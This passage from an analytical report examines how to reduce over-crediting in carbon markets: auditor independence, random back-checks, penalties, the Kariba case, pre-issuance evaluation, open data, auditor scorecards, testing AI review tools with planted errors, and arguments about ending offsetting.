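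The main weakness is that the auditor now depends on the registry. Isometric chooses an auditor only after its scientists and the developer have revised the project documents to meet its standard. An auditor that finds a serious fault must contradict the organisation that hired it and may hire it again. The auditor has even less reason to say that the registry's own protocol is too generous. Drawing auditors at random from a qualified pool would reduce this dependence, and participants in the ICVCM group suggested that a neutral third party could handle the fees.

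### Repeating part of the audit

The closest thing to a back-check that registries commonly use is a witness audit, in which an observer watches the auditor work. Puro.earth, a carbon removal registry, requires one for every auditor every five years, and Verra observes some audits in person or remotely. Witness audits show whether auditors can do the job properly, but auditors may be less careful when nobody is watching. Gujarat's back-checkers came unannounced after the auditor had left, so they checked work done without an observer present.

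A registry could do the same by drawing a new random sample of households, forest plots or meters and sending a second team. By visiting homes that staff had not prepared, the team could have found C-Quest's broken stoves. It could also have found the Chinese rice farmers who had never heard of their projects. The registry would have to make developers guarantee access before receiving credits, to avoid the refusals that German inspectors met in China.

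Back-checks, which repeat a sample of audits, need not be expensive. If an audit costs $40,000 and repeating it costs the same, re-checking 5% of audits adds an average of $2,000 per audit, or two cents a credit for a project with 100,000 credits. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding the checks, and auditors can't determine from a second visit what would have happened without the project.

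Registries may already do more checking than outsiders can see. ICVCM could not consistently find public records of systematic auditor oversight, according to its *Annual Assurance Report 2025*. The available evidence often concerned action taken after a problem, such as suspending an auditor.

### How much getting caught must cost

Back-checks deter cheating only if getting caught is expensive enough. Suppose a developer can sell 100,000 false credits at $5 each, for a gain of $500,000. The registry re-checks a random 5% of claims, and a re-check always exposes a false one. A developer who cares only about the expected profit will be honest if:

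chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain

If the chance of being caught is 5%, the cost of being caught must be more than $500,000 / 0.05, or $10 million, including repayment of the original $500,000. Some developers would be honest anyway, and others would be deterred by less because they value their reputation. But a firm can't lose more money than it has. C-Quest, for example, filed for bankruptcy four months after its settlement with the US authorities.

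Cheap automated re-checks could cover every claim, which changes the calculation. The detection rates below are invented.

| Type of re-check | Claims re-checked | False claims exposed | Cost needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough visit | 5% | 100% | $10 million |
| Visit that misses half | 5% | 50% | $20 million |
| Software, crude false data | 100% | 60% | $830,000 |
| Software, skilful forgery | 100% | 5% | $10 million |
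| Software, inflated baseline that follows the rules | 100% | 0% | No amount is enough |

The penalty needed to deter crude falsehoods falls to less than twice what the developer gains from them. A registry might be able to recover that much by withholding the developer's later credits. Checking every claim with weak software deters skilful forgery no better than thoroughly checking one claim in twenty.

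The re-check must also use different software or evidence from the original review, because a tool that wrongly approved a claim once will probably approve it again. If the software re-checks 2,000 honest claims and wrongly flags 2%, it will flag 40 honest claims, so somebody has to investigate each flag before the registry imposes a penalty.

Reopening old claims would also help. A developer who makes ten false claims, each with a 5% chance of a re-check, has a 40% chance of getting caught at least once. If getting caught once triggers a penalty for all ten claims, that penalty must exceed about $12.5 million to deter the developer. That is 2.5 times the total gain of $5 million, whereas the penalty for a single claim had to be 20 times the gain. Satellite archives make it practical to re-examine old forest claims, but the penalty works only if the developer is still in business to pay it.

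### Kariba and the limits of liability

In autumn 2025, Verra concluded that it had issued 15.2 million excess credits to the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, whose developer had left. Buyers had already used 10.3 million of them, and the other 4.9 million were still in registry accounts.

According to *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting* (Badgley, Allen and Chay, 2025), Verra invited the owners of the unused credits to cancel them, and South Pole, which had helped bring the credits to market, cancelled 2.5 million. Verra asked Carbon Green Investments, which owned the project, to compensate for the rest, but set no deadline in its announcement.

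Verra's rules normally let it recover excess credits from a project's future issuances or impose sanctions on the developer's account. Carbon Green Investments withdrew Kariba from the registry in 2024, which left no future issuances to recover credits from and no account to sanction. Badgley and colleagues point out that this gives the developer of any over-credited project a reason to withdraw it once the credits are sold.

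Verra also had reason to expect the company to resist. In a letter of 25 September 2025, quoted in REDD-Monitor's *The Kariba REDD project reveals a "deep structural flaw"*, the company said that the credits had passed five audits and that it was "not sure why Verra did not pick up any anomaly".

The ICVCM group's liability proposal probably wouldn't have made those auditors pay, because it covers severe over-issuance only when the methodology's calculation methods didn't cause it. Kariba's excess credits came from a deforestation forecast made under a lax methodology, so the auditors could say they had applied it correctly.

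Even if an auditor had been careless, it could not easily pay for an error this large. Replacing the 10.3 million used credits would cost about $37 million at $3.60 each, the price of the lowest-rated forest credits at the time. Participants in the ICVCM group warned that auditors' liability on large projects could be out of proportion to their fees. Full liability might drive auditing firms out of a market that already has too few.

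Verra could not easily pay either, since it entered 2025 with less than $24 million in net assets. The problem goes beyond Kariba, because a registry that earns 23 cents for issuing a credit must spend $3.60 to replace it. Replacing about 6% of its credits would use up all its issuance fees. Replacing Kariba's used credits from the reserve meant for fires and other reversals would take 14% of the reserve's 72 million credits.

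Cheap replacement credits may be over-credited too. If they came from projects like the typical one in the forest synthesis, which claimed 4.1 times its real benefit, Verra would need about 42 million of them to offset 10.3 million tonnes. At $3.60 each, they would cost about $150 million.

Verra's *October 2025 Newsletter* (2025) carried the headline "Cancels Excess Credits", but by late October South Pole's voluntary cancellation covered about a sixth of the excess, and Carbon Green Investments had not publicly agreed to replace the rest. The true excess may be larger, since REDD-Monitor reports a leaked South Pole estimate of 27 million credits and Verra had not released the calculation behind its own figure.

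Liability would work better if the registry held the money before anything went wrong, as Germany tried to do with bank guarantees. A registry could instead hold back some of each project's credits until an independent evaluation. Holding back 20% would cover an over-crediting ratio of up to 1.25. Covering a ratio of 4.1 would mean holding back 76%, which is close to issuing no credits until the evaluation.

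### Issuing credits after an independent comparison

Delacote and colleagues propose something close to this. They would let companies count credits as offsets only after an independent evaluation had confirmed the reductions. A new research body, modelled on the J-PAL network behind the Gujarat trial, would compare projects with similar places without projects. A few randomised trials would test whether its cheaper statistical methods were accurate.

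The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *How to make sure the nature credits you buy are real*, which summarises a study of seven nature markets, also recommends issuing credits only after such a comparison has shown an effect. Tom Swinfield co-wrote that study and also led the synthesis of forest evaluations, so the two recommendations to use matching are not fully independent.

This is the only design here that directly corrects an inflated baseline, the main cause of over-crediting in forest projects. But it works better for a large group of projects than for one. In the earlier forest example, the estimate of avoided loss had an error of about 11 hectares. A project with no effect and the same error would get a positive estimate half the time. If the registry credited positive results and ignored negative ones, that project would receive credits for an average of 4.4 hectares a year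 that it didn't save.

The registry could require a statistically significant result, but many useful projects would then receive nothing. In the forest synthesis, only 12 of the 44 projects would have passed. Pooling projects is better because negative results offset positive ones that arose by chance. If ten similar projects each have an independent error of 56%, the error in their total is about 18%. Pooling would not remove an error common to all of them, such as a missing cause of deforestation.

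Delacote and colleagues recommend pooling for another reason, to protect developers from a bad result in one place. They also suggest that buyers pay basic costs up front and the rest after the evaluation. Without such arrangements, developers may struggle to borrow, and communities that rely on carbon income could lose it.

Satellites have made forest comparisons fairly easy. Suitable data are harder to get for energy and industry, which account for most credits. A comparison can also fail if the data don't show the important difference, such as a timber company's existing plan to plant trees. Cookstove projects still need someone to collect honest data from households.

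According to the Leverhulme article, public data made every evaluation of a nature market possible. Delacote and colleagues want the law to require publication of exact project boundaries, the proposed counterfactual and the price paid. Respondents to the ICVCM survey suggested going further by storing data and documenting calculations so that others could reproduce each issuance. These records would let outsiders see why Verra and South Pole disagree about Kariba.

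Publishing existing files costs a registry little, and AI makes it much cheaper for outsiders to search thousands of them for errors. The registry would have to protect households' privacy, and developers may object that boundaries or prices are confidential. Publishing the files also has no effect unless somebody checks them and the registry acts on what they find. Even then, some false data could go unnoticed, since C-Quest could have published all its false survey answers without revealing that they were false.

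### Scorecards for auditors

Verra scores auditors on its project reviews, observed audits, sanctions and cooperation, and feedback from accreditation bodies. It sends each firm a private scorecard at least once a year and publishes a summary, last updated in April 2026. The benchmarks for each category come from the combined results of all auditors, so if every firm accepts inflated baselines, they can all meet the benchmark.

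Scores from random back-checks would be a better measure of accuracy, but most firms do too few audits for a precise result. If 20 back-checks of one firm's audits find two serious errors, the firm's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Pooling results across registries and counting individual measurements instead of whole audits would both help.

The effect also depends on who uses the scores. A registry that assigns auditors can give more work to the most accurate firms, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more, but a developer can use the same scores to find a lenient auditor.

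### Testing AI tools with planted errors

Respondents to the ICVCM survey wanted independent tests of digital tools against neutral reference data, such as detailed laser scans of forests. An AI agent that reads project documents needs a different test. The tester could take files that experts have carefully checked, plant errors in them and count how many the agent finds. The errors might include a permit with the wrong date, the same household in two projects, or cash flows that don't match the stated profit. The tester should also count false alarms, because an agent could find every planted error by flagging everything.

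The test needs many errors to measure a tool's catch rate precisely. If a tool finds 40 of 50, its true catch rate could be from about 67% to 89%. If it finds 400 of 500, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%. The tester should report each type of error separately, because catching every missing signature doesn't make up for overlooking an inflated fuel survey. Registries should expect large differences between tools, like those Litvak found in a similar test on psychology papers.

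The registry relies on the auditor and the tool together, so it should test them together. It could occasionally slip a file with planted errors into an auditor's normal work, then withdraw it before issuing any credits. It should also log each draft finding that the auditor changed or dismissed, with the reason. If an auditor approves 1,000 drafts without a change, the drafts may all have been good. But if the same auditor also approved 12 of 20 planted errors, rubber-stamping is a more likely explanation.

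These tests would take experts' time, and the registry would have to repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model. Publishing miss rates would let registries and auditors choose better tools, but it would also show cheats which errors are likely to pass. The tester could publish the rates for broad categories and keep the test files secret. Independent approval, which the digital working group recommended, is a weaker safeguard if it doesn't include a miss rate.

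Planted errors also test a tool only on the kinds of mistake the tester thought of. Inflated baselines are the hardest to test for, because a baseline can be inflated and still follow the rule, so a tool that calls it compliant may be right. A registry could add old projects that independent evaluators later found over-credited to the test set, and ask the tool separately whether each project followed the rule and whether its baseline was plausible.

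### Which designs address which cause

The table compares the designs with the three sources of excess credits.

| Design | Wrong baseline or no additionality | Measurement errors | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry selects and pays the auditor | Helps where the rule leaves room for judgement | Helps | Helps if the auditor investigates |
| Random back-checks | Little effect | Strong | Strong, with a new sample and guaranteed access |
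| Liability and penalties | Weak if the rule allowed the baseline | Helps if someone can pay | Helps if detection is likely and someone can pay |
| Independent comparison before issuance | Strong for forests, harder elsewhere | Helps if the evaluator measures both sides | Weak if the developer supplies the data |
| Open data and code | Helps outsiders expose bad baselines | Helps | Finds contradictions, but few careful forgeries |
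| Auditor scorecards | Little effect | Helps if the scores use back-checks | Helps if the scores use back-checks |
| AI tools tested with planted errors | Finds breaches of the rule, but not a bad rule | Helps where independent measurements exist | Finds familiar types of falsehood |

Random back-checks and independent comparisons are the strongest combination because they address different causes of over-crediting. But they do not fully cover projects that lack good comparison data, including much of energy and industry, and even a good comparison only estimates what would have happened without the project.

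### The case for ending offsetting

Some critics conclude that no reform of auditing will be enough and that companies should stop using credits to offset their emissions. An offset sets an emission that certainly happened against a reduction that nobody can observe directly. Developers and many registries earn more when more credits are issued, and buyers can claim carbon neutrality cheaply. Better auditing doesn't remove those incentives, so people will keep looking for ways around each new rule.

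Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and climate change, makes much of the same argument in a 2026 report. Lang (2026), in *UN special rapporteur warns that carbon markets fail*, quotes the report's warning that structural problems "allow routine circumvention of even well-designed rules" despite two decades of reform. Morgera found insufficient evidence that credits can help states meet their obligations to prevent climate harm. In the passages Lang quotes, she calls for an "urgent reassessment" of carbon markets but not for an end to offsetting.

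The harm from a bad credit depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. Suppose a company buys 100,000 credits, of which 16,000 are real. If it would have cut its emissions by 100,000 tonnes instead, the purchase leaves an extra 84,000 tonnes in the atmosphere. If it would have made no cuts and bought nothing, the purchase removes or avoids 16,000 tonnes. Opponents of offsetting worry mainly that companies will buy credits instead of cutting emissions, while defenders worry mainly about losing money from companies that would otherwise do nothing.

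Companies could keep funding projects without claiming to offset their own emissions. Delacote and colleagues suggest this for credits that fail an independent evaluation, and ending offsetting would extend it to all credits. The European Union has already banned climate neutrality claims based on carbon credits. Delacote and colleagues argue against such a ban in the United States and prefer strict disclosure, so that buyers can use credits that have proved effective.

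Others see enough progress to continue. In *The carbon credits debate is finally shifting*, Kenber and Axelsson (2026) write that integrity is noticeably improving and that, though they once represented opposing positions, they now largely agree on how companies should use credits. Kenber works for VCMI, an initiative that advises companies on using credits, and Axelsson works for the research programme Oxford Net Zero.

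Ending offsetting would probably reduce the money available for projects, since some companies pay only because they can claim to be carbon neutral. How much would remain is uncertain. Delacote and colleagues cite evidence that many buyers care more about benefits such as wildlife protection than about verified tonnes, so some might keep paying. A project that exaggerated its results would still waste their money, but it would no longer give them a reason to emit more.
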